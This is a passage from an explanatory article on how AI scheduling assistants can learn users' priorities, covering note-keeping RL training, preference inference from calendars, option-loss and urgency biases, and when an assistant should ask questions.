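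The models are also old: Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and the others in 2025. The abstract of Li and colleagues' July 2026 version still gives the original figures. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with ambiguous flight reservations, the newest models of October 2026 behaved very differently from earlier ones, so today's best models may well make fewer mistakes here too.

### Training a model to keep notes

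Li and colleagues propose a training method called PEARL as a remedy. They started with Qwen3-4B, a small model, and gave it a list of up to ten notes, each at most 350 characters long. A note might record that this user puts equipment checks ahead of routine meetings. The list is empty at the start of the year, and the model can read or rewrite it before each decision.

They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a higher reward. The reward for decision t in a sequence of N decisions is

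r = λ₁ × valid + λ₂ × correct + 0.5(t/N) × ranking + 0.5(1 − t/N) × notes

The first term rewards an answer in the right format, and the second rewards choosing the right event. The ranking score falls from 1 to 0 as the right event moves from first place to last. The notes score is 1 if the model used its list validly. λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights.

Each training sequence had 20 decisions. From the first decision to the last, the value of using the list fell from 0.475 to zero, while the value of a perfect ranking rose from 0.025 to 0.5. This gives the model a reason to write notes early, when it has little information about the user, and to apply them later.

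The notes score doesn't depend on the quality of the notes. But the model attempts each sequence several times, and at each decision, training compares the attempts by their total reward from that point on. An attempt with misleading notes tends to earn less on later decisions, so training should gradually discourage such notes.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Wrong choices over the year | Change in error rate, first to last quarter |
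|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45% | +3% |
| Untrained, with the list | 41% | −5% |
| Supervised tuning | 27% | −33% |
| PEARL | 12% | −76% |

PEARL made fewer than half as many errors as a version of the model trained directly on the correct answers, a method called supervised tuning. It made about a third as many as GPT-5, a far larger model. Training took about 40 hours of computing on specialised chips.

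The list alone made little difference to an untrained model. The reason PEARL did better than supervised tuning is less clear, because PEARL had both the list and reinforcement learning, while the supervised version had neither. Li and colleagues credit learning over long sequences of decisions. To check this, they would need to test a supervised model with the list, or a model trained by reinforcement learning without it.

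### Would it work for a real person?

The hidden rules depend on a user's job, so two doctoral students in the data may well share the same priorities. The training data came from four synthetic organisations with ten users each. Li and colleagues pooled all the calendars and split them at random, 80% for training and 20% for validation. A random split can put the same job in both sets, so PEARL may have learned during training what doctoral students generally put first. At test time it would then only need to identify the user's job, which the organisation chart shows.

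PEARL's error rate fell by three-quarters over the year, so it probably learned from each user's decisions. A model that relied only on the job title would do as well in January as in December, because the title is there from the start. But PEARL may have learned only which of a few familiar sets of rules applied to each user, which is easier than learning unfamiliar priorities. A stricter test would keep some jobs out of the training data entirely, or include users whose priorities are unusual for their job, such as a doctoral student who never misses the reading group.

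The benchmark also leaves out most of what a real assistant can do, including placing a tentative hold, asking the user a question and moving an event. In the doctoral student's conflict described earlier, the equipment check runs from 14:32 to 14:40, and the model must decline a reading group that runs from 14:38 to 15:44. A real student could do the check and join the reading group two minutes late. The model answer also suggests moving another declined event, a session on data processing, to 14:45, but the scoring ignores such suggestions. A model trained on this reward learns to choose one event even when both would fit.

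Declining an event has no consequences later in the simulated year, because the program generates the conflicts beforehand. Skipping a weekly meeting, for example, doesn't create a backlog that makes the next one more urgent. A model could get every decision right by learning which events usually take priority, without distinguishing an event's value from how easily it can be made up later.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions also depend on things no calendar records, such as tiredness or tension between coworkers, and they say the system isn't ready for deployment. PTIME's history suggests that the next step is to test the new system with people who rely on it for their own meetings.

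### Learning from a calendar as it stands

An assistant with a new user may have no record of past conflicts, but the user's calendar still contains some information about their priorities, because they have been arranging it for years. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) develops this idea for robots. If someone has been walking around a room and a fragile vase in their path is still intact, they probably took care to avoid it, so a robot should too. Unlike an impact penalty, this method protects the vase because the person seems to want it intact.

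The method considers every way the present state s₀ could have come about:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σₕ P(h | θ)

Here θ stands for the person's preferences, and h runs over all the histories of their actions that end in s₀. The robot looks for the preferences that make the present state most likely. In another grid-world test, the vase stood where the person would never have gone. The intact vase was therefore almost no evidence of their preferences, and the method gave the robot little reason to avoid breaking it.

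The same distinction applies to free time. Suppose a user's Friday afternoons have been empty for ten weeks, and someone asks for that time about once every two weeks. A user with no special wish to keep Fridays free might accept 80% of these requests, which makes the chance of ten empty Fridays in a row about 2%. A user who protects Fridays might accept only 5%, which makes the chance 78%. The empty afternoons are about 40 times more likely if the user protects them. But if someone asks only about once a year, the two chances are 85% and 99%, so the empty afternoons provide almost no evidence of what the user wants.

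An assistant also needs to take the same care when inferring priorities from calendar entries. A one-to-one that has kept a popular hour for two years, despite competing requests most weeks, is probably important to somebody. A reminder that has repeated at 07:00 for as long may still be there only because nobody bothered to delete it.

The method also assumes that the person created the present state. Much of a calendar comes from other people's invitations, company-wide meetings and the software's default settings. A meeting may last half an hour because that was the default length. After a few months of work, the assistant is also learning partly from arrangements it made itself.

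### When silence counts as agreement

The Calendar Apprentice filled in its suggestions as default values and learned from the resulting entries. If the user left a poor suggestion alone because changing it wasn't worth the trouble, the program recorded it as the right answer and became more likely to suggest it again.

Suppose the user always prefers the talk, but the assistant gives the slot to the one-to-one by default and the user changes this only 30% of the time. The record will show the one-to-one getting the slot in about 70% of conflicts. An assistant that follows the most common outcome in the whole record will keep its default indefinitely and become more confident in it every week.

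A shorter memory helps the assistant correct a wrong default. Suppose an assistant follows the majority of the last five outcomes, like one of Blum's simple predictors, and all five initially agree with the wrong default. If the user changes that default 30% of the time, the assistant needs about 18 conflicts on average to switch to the talk. After that, the user has no reason to change anything, so the correct default lasts. But if the user changes the wrong default only 10% of the time, the switch takes about 240 conflicts, which is probably longer than most people stay in the same job.

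The assistant could correct for this if it knew how often the user lets a wrong default stand. Let p be the share of conflicts in which the user really prefers the one-to-one, and c the chance that the user changes a default they disagree with. The one-to-one then gets the slot with these frequencies:

- If the one-to-one is the default: p + (1 − p)(1 − c)
- If the talk is the default: pc

With only one default, the assistant can't estimate p and c separately, because a satisfied user and an inattentive one leave the same record. It can if it alternates the defaults and compares how often the one-to-one gets the slot under each. The frequency when the one-to-one is the default, minus the frequency when the talk is, always equals 1 − c. In the example, these frequencies are 70% and 0, so c is 30%. The second frequency equals pc, so p must be 0.

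This requires the assistant to sometimes offer a default it believes is worse. That is acceptable only if the user can easily reverse it, and it is better if the user has agreed to the experiment. The method also assumes that the user is equally likely to notice either kind of mistake, but people may be quicker to notice that a meeting with a colleague has disappeared than that they never heard about a talk.

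Standing rules make the problem worse, because the user doesn't see the individual decisions. If Copilot declines every invitation that conflicts with an existing meeting, c may be close to 0, and a year without complaints is almost no evidence the user likes the results. An assistant should therefore log whether the user made each decision, changed it or left it alone. It can learn from the first two as usual, but it should treat the third as missing data unless it knows the user looked at the decision.

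## Do people's choices about disappearing options show what they value?

Even when a user makes every decision personally, an assistant can draw the wrong conclusions from the record of those decisions. People often give up more to keep an option from disappearing than the option seems to be worth to them, and an assistant that copies their choices may do the same. But if it corrects those choices, it may override something the user really wants.

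### Three doors

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, studied this with a computer game. Each player had 100 clicks and three doors. Clicking on a door opened a room but earned nothing. Each click inside a room earned a small random sum, which in the first experiment averaged 3 cents in every room, though players didn't know this. For some players the doors stayed open. For the others, every click shrank the two unused doors by a fifteenth of their full width. A door vanished for good after 15 clicks without a visit, but one click on it before then restored it to full size.

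The 157 players switched rooms 7.5 times on average when the doors stayed open and 16.7 times when the doors shrank. They earned 8% and 14% less, respectively, than they would have by staying in one room throughout. A player can keep all three doors open to the end with about 14 switches by moving to the next room after every seven clicks, so players with shrinking doors switched slightly more on average than they needed to keep every door open.

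This alone doesn't show a mistake, as Shin and Ariely point out, because players had to look around to learn what the rooms paid. So in a second experiment, with 50 clicks, some players had a practice game first, and others saw a graph of the payoffs and learned that the averages were equal. The information reduced switching overall, but it didn't detectably narrow the gap between shrinking and permanent doors. Players with permanent doors stopped visiting one of the three rooms after about 10 clicks, while those with shrinking doors kept visiting all three until about click 27. In a third experiment, players paid 3 cents per switch on top of losing a click, and those with shrinking doors still switched more than twice as often as the others.

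Shin and Ariely considered two explanations, that people may want flexibility or that they may simply dislike losing things. To tell these apart, the researchers ran a fourth experiment in which some players could press a button to bring back a vanished door, at a price they knew in advance.

| Doors | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| Always open | 6.1 |
| Shrinking, gone for good | 12.8 |
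| Shrinking, free to bring back | 10.4 |
| Shrinking, 6 cents to bring back | 13.0 |
| Shrinking, 30 cents to bring back | 12.1 |

A player who can bring a door back for free loses no flexibility when it vanishes, so they have no more reason to protect it than a permanent door. These players still switched far more often than those with permanent doors, which suggests they disliked the disappearance itself. However, each group had only about 18 players, so a moderate wish for flexibility could have gone unnoticed. Some players may also not have trusted the button to bring a door back.

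### When keeping a door open makes sense

Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect, but they disagree with Shin and Ariely about how irrational it is. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. Players with shrinking doors still had four to six doors open at the end when all the rooms gave the same average reward, but only one to three when some rooms gave five times as much as others. People therefore seem fairly willing to drop an option once they can see it is worse. The players also differed a great deal. Of the eight with permanent doors and equal rooms, six soon settled on a room and two kept exploring to the end, so a correction based on the average player could be quite wrong for a particular user.

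Keeping other rooms open is also sensible if the current one may get worse. In *Foraging for Alternatives*, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) turned the rooms into casinos and told 63 students rumours about them. One casino's slot machines supposedly paid less with use, another's paid more, and a third's stayed the same. In fact, use didn't change the payoffs in any casino. The threat of closure increased switching most in the casino where machines supposedly paid less with use, which is where a player would most need an alternative. It also caused some extra switching where the machines supposedly improved, but this reduced profits there only slightly. Neth and colleagues argue that this too may be a reasonable habit, because outside a laboratory people can rarely be sure that an option won't get worse.

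Navarro, Tran and Baz (2018), in *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task*, tested the habit in games where payoffs did change. Across two online experiments, 700 people each made 50 choices among six options. For some players, an option vanished if they went 15 choices without picking it. The figures below show how often players in the first experiment chose one of the two best options in their last five choices. An option that had vanished could still count as one of the best two.

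| Payoffs | Options always available | Options can vanish |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 96% | 82% |
| Changing slowly | 68% | 54% |
| Changing fast | 50% | 41% |

Part of the fall is unavoidable, since a good option may already be gone. Navarro and colleagues therefore compared the players with a computer model that keeps a running estimate of each option's payoff and chooses each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. They set the model's parameters to the true values for each game instead of fitting them to the players' choices. The model predicted people's choices well when options were permanent. When options could vanish, people typically had three or four of the six options left at the end, while the model had one or two.

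The model doesn't account for options disappearing, so a sensible player might well keep more of them than it does. But people also chose good options less often than the model did, which suggests that keeping the extra options wasn't worthwhile. People were also steadily more drawn to an endangered option as its counter ran down, even between 15 and 11 choices left, when they were in no real danger of losing it.

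Together, these experiments suggest that saving an option is reasonable when its value is unknown or may change and enough time remains to benefit from it. It is a mistake, at least financially, when the player knows the option is no better than the others or can get it back for free. For example, a user might attend every fourth session of a working group just to stay on its list. That may be worthwhile if the group's subject could become important to them, but not if the organiser would readmit them at any time.

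### A short deadline and a smaller reward

Zhu et al. studied the mere urgency effect, the pull of a task that merely seems about to expire. In one experiment, volunteers could do only one of two tasks, with a reward of three chocolates for one and five for the other. The Press Herald, an American newspaper, reports that 31% chose the smaller reward when that task had the shorter deadline. *Mere Urgency Effect*, from the marketing newsletter Why We Buy, reports that 13.3% chose it without the urgency, and gives the deadlines as 10 minutes and 24 hours. Later experiments with money found the same tendency.

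Urgency changed the choices of perhaps one person in six. ATD (2018), an association for workplace trainers, writes that most people choose the urgent task over the more important one, but more than two-thirds of the people in this experiment didn't.

People can have good reasons to do urgent work first, such as getting a reward sooner or being able to do the important work afterwards, but Zhu et al. designed their experiments to rule these out. According to Medical Xpress (2018), they think people with limited time focus on how long they have rather than on what they will get, and the effect was stronger in people who generally feel busy. If so, an assistant might weaken the effect by showing the rewards next to the deadlines. Busy people are also the most likely to want a scheduling assistant, so their records may contain more of these choices than most people's.

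The effect doesn't appear everywhere, though. Wu's (2024) master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, describes a game with six tasks, each with its own deadline and number of points. Players didn't have time for all six. Some put the tasks in order before they began, while others picked one task at a time and couldn't go back. The planners earned a median of 90% of the best possible score, compared with 81% for the others.

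Players who didn't plan paid too much attention to points and too little to deadlines, the opposite of the mere urgency effect. A simulated player earned 82% of the best score on average by always taking the most valuable task, and 85% by always taking the most urgent one. Wu suggests that the tasks differed more in value than those in Zhu et al., and that the instructions to earn as many points as possible drew attention to value. The game was different, so this was not a direct replication, but an assistant that assumed all users overrate deadlines would have made these players' choices worse.

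### Correcting a choice or respecting it

An assistant could try to model the bias. In the earlier choice model, each request's score was its irrecoverable loss, v(1 − ρ). A designer could add a term for the pull of a closing deadline:

score = v(1 − ρ) + κu

Here u is 1 if the request is about to expire and 0 otherwise, and κ (kappa) measures how strongly the approaching expiry attracts the user, apart from any real loss. Suppose the user repeatedly attends webinars whose registration closes that night, each time giving up something whose loss is 3. If the assistant estimates the loss from missing a webinar at 2, either κ is above 1 or the user values webinars more than the assistant thinks.

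Comparing these choices with the user's response to webinars that stay open for registration doesn't show whether the user is biased, because an unbiased user would also feel less need to attend those now. The assistant needs cases where expiry doesn't affect what the user can get later, like the door that players could bring back for free. A calendar contains few such cases. One might be a user hurrying to confirm a tentative hold that they could always renew without giving anything up.

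Even a good estimate of κ wouldn't show whether the assistant should remove it. Navarro and colleagues suggest that players may act as if payoffs change faster than they really do, or that they may find saving an option rewarding in itself. An assistant could reasonably correct a false belief about payoffs. But if players find losing an option unpleasant, giving up a little in earnings to avoid that may reflect a real preference.

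The evidence is mixed. Navarro and colleagues' players kept fewer options in their second and third games, as we would expect if some of the behaviour was a mistake. But in Shin and Ariely's second experiment, players who had practised with shrinking doors held on to them even longer in the real game. Shin and Ariely think feeling the losses during practice made players more determined to avoid further losses.

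An assistant could instead learn mainly from choices the user makes in advance, for example by giving more weight to a plan made on Sunday than to a booking made ten minutes before an offer closes. Wu's results support this, but less strongly than the scores suggest. Planners could rearrange their list before submitting it, so they had a chance to experiment. Wu also excluded 57 planners and only 24 of the others for scoring no better than chance in most rounds, which probably exaggerated the benefit of planning.

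Research on advance commitments gives further reason for caution. Reiff, Dai and colleagues (2023) found in *Save More Today or Tomorrow* that offering people a choice between saving more now and saving more later reduced their retirement savings, because the offer made saving seem less urgent. Advance choices therefore depend partly on how they are presented. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce a well-known experiment on using deadlines to reduce procrastination. A user who plans on Sunday also may not yet know why Thursday's one-to-one will be important.

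The assistant could also show the user the trade-off and let them decide. For a webinar, it might point out that registration closes tonight, that the same webinar runs again in March, and that attending now means missing the one-to-one. This won't always change the choice. Shin and Ariely's players kept protecting their doors after learning that the rooms paid the same, and after the cost of switching appeared on the screen. But if a user understands the trade-off and still makes the same choice, the assistant has much less reason to think it knows better.

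This seems the safest approach when the loss is large enough to justify an interruption. A model of the user's bias can still help the assistant decide which choices to show, and if the model is wrong, the user only has to answer an unnecessary question. For small conflicts, choices made in advance are probably a good enough guide. The extra loss in the first door experiment was about 6% of earnings, so a designer shouldn't accept much risk of overriding real preferences to remove it.

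### "Final session"

Sellers have a reason to make ordinary offers look as if they are about to disappear. Shin and Ariely mention extended warranties and photographs of rafting trips, which customers can often buy only on the spot, and suspect that this makes people more likely to buy them. Sugden and colleagues (2019) note that, in economic theory, time-limited offers discourage people from looking for better prices. They can do this even when the deadline is genuine, but if it is false, the customer could have kept looking without losing the offer.

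An assistant that takes the seller's word is just as easy to mislead, even if it has no aversion to loss. Suppose a software company advertises the "final session" of a demonstration that is worth 2 to the user and clashes with the one-to-one. If the claim is true, missing the demonstration loses all 2. If there is another session next week and ρ is 0.9, missing it loses only 0.2. The irrecoverable loss from missing the one-to-one is 0.6, so the assistant will choose the demonstration if it believes the company.

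It should instead treat the claim as evidence that may be weak. Say one in ten of the company's demonstrations really is the last, and the company writes "final session" on 90% of those and 60% of the others. The chance that this one is the last is then

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

The expected loss from missing it is about 0.46, so the one-to-one should keep the slot. The assistant could estimate the 60% by checking how often the company held another demonstration after a supposedly final one. A person in a hurry probably won't check, and an assistant can't do so if it reads only today's invitation.

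False claims also distort what the assistant learns from past choices. Suppose the user believed the company and skipped the one-to-one. The user thought that missing the demonstration would lose its full value, so the choice shows only that the demonstration was worth more than 0.6 to them. If the assistant knows there is another demonstration next week and uses a ρ of 0.9, it will conclude that 0.1 × v was more than 0.6, and so that the demonstration was worth more than 6. This estimate is ten times too high because it relies on information the user didn't have. The assistant should therefore interpret a past choice using the ρ that the user believed at the time, and use the true ρ for its next decision.

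## When should the assistant ask the user?

The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning an answer before deciding. The assistant should ask the user if this value outweighs the burden of asking, including any harm from delay.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose an assistant has to choose between two requests and is 70% sure which one the user would pick. A wrong choice harms the user by 10 units, and a question harms them by 2 units because it takes time and attention. Acting without asking does 0.3 × 10 = 3 units of harm on average. An answer would prevent that harm, so asking leaves the user 3 − 2 = 1 unit better off on average. With these numbers, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 80% sure.

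If the assistant has a 0.3 chance of choosing wrongly but can repair the mistake at a loss of 1, the expected loss from acting is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Asking the user means a loss of 2, so the assistant should act and tell the user what it did.

Suppose the assistant can't repair a wrong choice, and there is a 20% chance that an offer worth 8 lapses before the user replies. The delay adds 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 to the expected loss from asking, raising it from 2 to 3.6, compared with 3 for acting. The assistant should act on its best guess or place a hold while it asks. A free hold brings the expected loss from asking back down to 2, so a hold is worth up to 1 to the user. This calculation assumes that the user would have wanted the offer. If there is only a 70% chance of that, the delay adds 1.12, and asking without a hold is worse than acting by just 0.12.

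The user may also answer wrongly. If a user in a hurry gets one answer in ten wrong, the remaining mistakes cause an average loss of 1, and asking is no better than acting, even without a deadline.

The value of a question is the average value of the best choice after each possible answer, minus the value of the best choice now. It has the same form as the option value of waiting, except that the assistant has to ask for the information instead of waiting for it to arrive. It is zero when every answer leads to the same choice. In the Thursday conflict, missing the talk loses 3.6 and missing the one-to-one usually loses 0.6, so the assistant picks the talk. If there is a 10% chance that this week's one-to-one can't wait, in which case missing it loses all 6, asking about it is worth 0.1 × (6 − 3.6) = 0.24, which may well be less than the loss from interrupting the user.

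### Choosing the question

In the Bayesian approach to preference elicitation, the assistant keeps a probability distribution over what the user might value. For each possible question, it estimates how likely each answer is, how that answer would change the distribution, and what it would then choose. It asks the question it expects to improve the decision most, and stops when no question would improve the decision enough to justify asking. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) places Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) and Boutilier (2002) in this tradition. Boutilier modelled the questions as a sequential decision problem in which the assistant can't observe the user's values directly.

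A simpler method picks the question whose answer carries the most information. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) points out that often only a small part of that information affects the decision. Suppose the assistant has no idea whether a haircut on Thursday is worth 0.2 or 1. Asking would provide a full bit of information, but the assistant would choose the talk over the haircut either way. Asking whether the one-to-one can wait would provide less than half a bit, because the assistant is already 90% sure of the answer, but of the two questions, only this one could change the choice.

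Some methods need only ranges instead of probabilities. They use minimax regret, so they pick the request whose worst regret is smallest. Suppose the assistant knows this much:

| Request | Irrecoverable loss if missed | Worst regret if chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | 3 to 4 | 2 |
| One-to-one | 0.5 to 5 | 3.5 |
| Haircut | 0 to 1 | 5 |

The talk's worst regret is 2, because missing the one-to-one might lose 5 and missing the talk only 3. Braziunas and Boutilier, in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), describe a strategy that asks only about the current best choice and the rival that could beat it by most. Here those are the talk and the one-to-one, and the assistant should ask about the one-to-one because its possible loss has the wider range. If the user says that missing it would lose less than 3, the talk's worst regret falls to zero. A choice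 with zero worst regret is certain to be the user's favourite, as *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) explains. If missing the one-to-one would lose more than 3, the assistant should switch to it, and its worst regret is now 1. The assistant can stop there if asking another question would be worse for the user than a loss of 1.

Most users can't put a number on how bad it would be to miss a meeting, but they can say which of two meetings would be worse to miss. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) describes a method that asks the user to compare the current best option with its strongest challenger, defined as the one with the largest expected regret rather than the largest possible regret.

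### Comparisons, ranks and "could this wait?"

The form of a question affects what the assistant can do with the answer.

| Question | What the assistant learns | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| "The talk or the one-to-one this Thursday?" | Which loss is larger this time | Why, and so what to do next time |
| "How do these kinds of meeting rank?" | An order it can use without interrupting | The size of the gaps, and this week's circumstances |
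| "Could this wait until next month?" | Roughly how large ρ is | How much the request is worth |

Asking the user for a direct comparison is best for a single important conflict, because the user can take into account things the calendar doesn't contain. A complete ranking takes many more comparisons. Putting 20 kinds of meeting in order takes at least 62 yes-or-no comparisons in the worst case.

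Ranks set in advance avoid interruptions, but they don't show how much more the user values one event than another, and the rule based on irrecoverable loss depends on that difference. A user who ranks the one-to-one above the talk might value them at 6 and 4, or at 6 and 0.5. With the usual recoverable shares, the talk should get the slot in the first case and the one-to-one in the second.

Asking the user about waiting probably adds the most to what an assistant already knows, because it can learn little about ρ from a calendar and can infer only v(1 − ρ) from past choices. The assistant should name the actual alternative, such as next Thursday at 14:00, because "later" may mean a time that is already full. To avoid interrupting the user, it could ask the organiser some questions instead, such as whether anyone will record the talk.

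People may not know their preferences until they see a concrete proposal. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) simulated nearly 3,500 conversations about start times for ten schools, with language models playing parents, principals and officials. Conversations led to the best possible schedule 65% of the time. A single exchange did so 17% of the time, even when the simulated person tried to explain everything at the start. But each simulated person had fixed preferences, so the experiment measures how well a conversation draws out preferences, not whether it helps people form them. For a calendar assistant, the results suggest showing the user two complete versions of the week and asking which is better.

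The assistant also has to ask about standing preferences before it needs them. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 synthetic users 284 unstated rules, 40 of them about scheduling. An agent first helped a user with everyday tasks and could ask about anything, then had to act while the user was offline. For example, one user avoided crowded or loud events, and an agent that had never asked about this would later accept an invitation to one.

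Eight models from the first half of 2026 scored 62 to 77 percentage points lower without being told the relevant rule than when they were told it. Encouraging them to ask closed at most 15.5% of that gap. The gap overstates the problem in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept only rules that a sensible agent would break by default. For more than a quarter of the rules, there was also no earlier task that involved the same kind of action. But the small effect of encouragement suggests that the models had trouble thinking of useful questions even when they were encouraged to ask.

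### Letting a language model do the calculation

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that calculates the value of each question during its conversation with the user. The language model lists what the user might want and assigns each possibility a probability. It proposes a few multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, predicts the answers to each, and estimates how each answer would change the probabilities. The agent then asks the question whose value most exceeds the penalty for asking, or acts if no question's value exceeds that penalty.

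Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing an animal, diagnosing a patient, recommending a flight and shopping from a vague request. They compared it with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold and used the best one for the comparison.

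The animal and medical tasks show how the stakes affect the number of questions worth asking. A correct animal scored 1 and a correct diagnosis 10, and each question subtracted 0.05. In one animal example, the value-of-information agent guessed after eight questions, at 55% confidence, while an agent with a 90% confidence threshold gave the same answer after 17. In one medical example, the threshold agent stopped at question nine and got the diagnosis wrong, while the value-of-information agent asked four more questions and got it right.

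These are the combined scores on the two tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, by up to 1.36 points. That count seems generous, because in their detailed results for GPT-4.1, asking a fixed number of questions scored 14.40 on the guessing tasks against 14.14 for their method, and asking nothing did slightly better on shopping when each question carried a penalty of 0.05. Still, the method came close to the best alternative in most conditions without tuning, which is useful for an assistant that both schedules lunches and books non-refundable flights.

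The last row of the table is more worrying. An agent with accurate estimates would ask only when that helped, so on average it would do no worse than an agent that asked nothing. This agent therefore seems to overestimate what it will learn. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. An assistant that is 85% confident but right only 60% of the time would act without asking in the opening example and lose 4 on average, twice what it would lose by asking. A designer could reduce this problem by checking the assistant's past guesses against the user's corrections.

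The method also assumes that answers arrive immediately and that every question burdens the user equally. A scheduling assistant would have to account for the chance that an offer lapses while it waits for an answer.

### Questions that can't change the choice

Li and colleagues' *Ask, Relax, or Act?* uses a simpler test, a shared-action rule that doesn't require probabilities. If some choice is acceptable whatever the missing preference turns out to be, the assistant should act. If each possible preference has an acceptable choice but no single choice works for all of them, it should ask. If nothing satisfies the stated requirements, asking about preferences won't help, and the assistant should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements.

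In one example, four people choose among four apartments, and the rule is to pick the apartment whose lowest ranking from any resident is highest. With complete rankings, apartment 1 wins. If the only uncertainty is whether one resident prefers apartment 3 to apartment 1, apartment 1 wins either way, so the model should pick it. If the uncertainty is whether that resident prefers apartment 1 to apartment 2, the winner depends on the answer, so the model should ask. In another version, the apartment must cost at most 7,000 and be at most 18 minutes away. No apartment meets both limits, so the model should suggest raising one of them.

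Li and colleagues gave models 4,320 such tasks, a quarter of them about scheduling meetings. Acting was the right decision in half of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra decided correctly in 92.6% of them. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted, an error rate of 14% on those tasks and less than 1% on the rest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 also made most of its errors, 468 of 551, on tasks where it should have acted. Meeting scheduling was among the easier parts, and Claude decided correctly in 95.7% of those tasks and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.1%.

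On half of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested instructions that specified exactly what an action, a question or a proposed change had to contain. These instructions raised Astra's accuracy from 92.6% to 94.6%. Also requiring supporting evidence, such as the best choice under each possible preference, raised accuracy to 97.6% and removed about two-thirds of the original errors. The share of answers with both the right decision and acceptable content rose from 51% to 97%, though much of that gain came from fixing a mismatch between the original instructions and what the checker accepted.

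Designers can apply the evidence requirement to scheduling assistants. Before asking the user a question, an assistant could list what it would do after each possible answer, and drop the question if the actions are all the same.

The shared-action rule still produces too many questions for a calendar, because it doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure and can repair a mistake at a loss of 1. No choice is right in every case, so under the rule it must ask, even though acting has a much lower expected loss. The rule is more useful for eliminating questions than for justifying them.

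### Models that assume an answer

Other experiments found the opposite error. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, asked four models, mostly from 2025, about preferences that the data left open. The models often answered anyway, and in several settings they almost never recognised that the question had no answer. For example, given only someone's ranking of single items, they assumed that a bundle with the top item was better than any bundle without it, even if the first had one item and the second had 20, and they rarely mentioned this assumption. A calendar assistant that reasoned this way would give up a whole day of useful meetings to keep the top-ranked one.

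The results are less contradictory than they look. Li and colleagues told the models that they could ask, while the basic prompt in the August study gave no hint that a question might be unanswerable. When Hosseini and colleagues added "not enough information" to a list of answers, the models recognised unanswerable questions more often, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began to choose that option when the data were sufficient. Most of the models in the October study were also newer. Which error a model makes probably depends largely on its instructions, so a designer should test an assistant both on conflicts where it needs to ask and on similar ones where it doesn't.

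Benchmarks differ in what they count as an error. *AgentAbstain* (2026) counts it as a failure if an agent silently picks among ambiguous options, or takes a consequential action and mentions its doubts only afterwards. *AgentHabit* (2026) instead sorts behaviour into categories such as asking and waiting, going ahead while asking, and going ahead with a stated assumption. *AgentAbstain*'s stricter standard is right for a non-refundable flight, but applying it to meetings that the assistant can easily move back might teach the assistant to interrupt for no reason.

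### Conflicts that nobody mentioned

An assistant can estimate the value of asking a question only if it has noticed that something might be wrong. *PACE*, by Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), tests whether assistants notice, using 3,249 requests that look ordinary on their own. Each synthetic user has about 2,000 recorded facts, of which about four matter for a given request. In one case, the user wants to register for a 19:00 exam. A workshop ends at 18:10, the user has to pick up identification from a hotel by 18:30, and the exam centre is 45 minutes away. None of these facts alone rules out the exam. Other conflicts involve personal constraints, such as a friend's shellfish allergy, or current conditions, such as live music at the user's usual quiet café.

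An answer passed if it reached the right decision for the right reason. These are the pass rates for GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model:

| What the model received | Requests with a conflict | Requests without one |
|---|---|---|
| Facts found by similarity of meaning to the request | 34% | 92% |
| All the facts | 56% | 91% |
| Facts found by a search for possible conflicts | 59% | 92% |
| Only the relevant facts | 77% | 98% |

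Searching for relevant facts using only the user's request works badly because those facts may have little to do with its wording, as with a shellfish allergy and a request for a restaurant. Kim and colleagues' own search method first lists ways the request could fail, then looks for facts about each of them and for related facts. This helped, but the method found all the relevant facts in its top ten results for only about 13% of requests. Even when the model had exactly the right facts, it failed on nearly a quarter of the conflicts, so finding the facts is only part of the difficulty.

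The benchmark used small models and synthetic lives, and stronger models may do better. Declining a conflicting request is also the correct answer in the benchmark, while a real assistant could ask whether the user has arranged for someone else to collect the identification. The simplest lesson for scheduling is to check travel time and the events before and after a request before accepting it, because an event can fit into an empty hour and still be impossible.

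### While the question is open

The assistant can keep working while it waits for the user's answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that rely on one person for answers. That person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Each agent can ask, search existing records for the answer, or do work that doesn't depend on it. If an agent finds the answer before the person replies, it withdraws the question.

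Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the user's email, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search succeeds with probability 25%. If it fails, the second succeeds with probability 17%, and if that fails too, the third succeeds with probability 10%. At some point, asking the user becomes a better choice than searching again.

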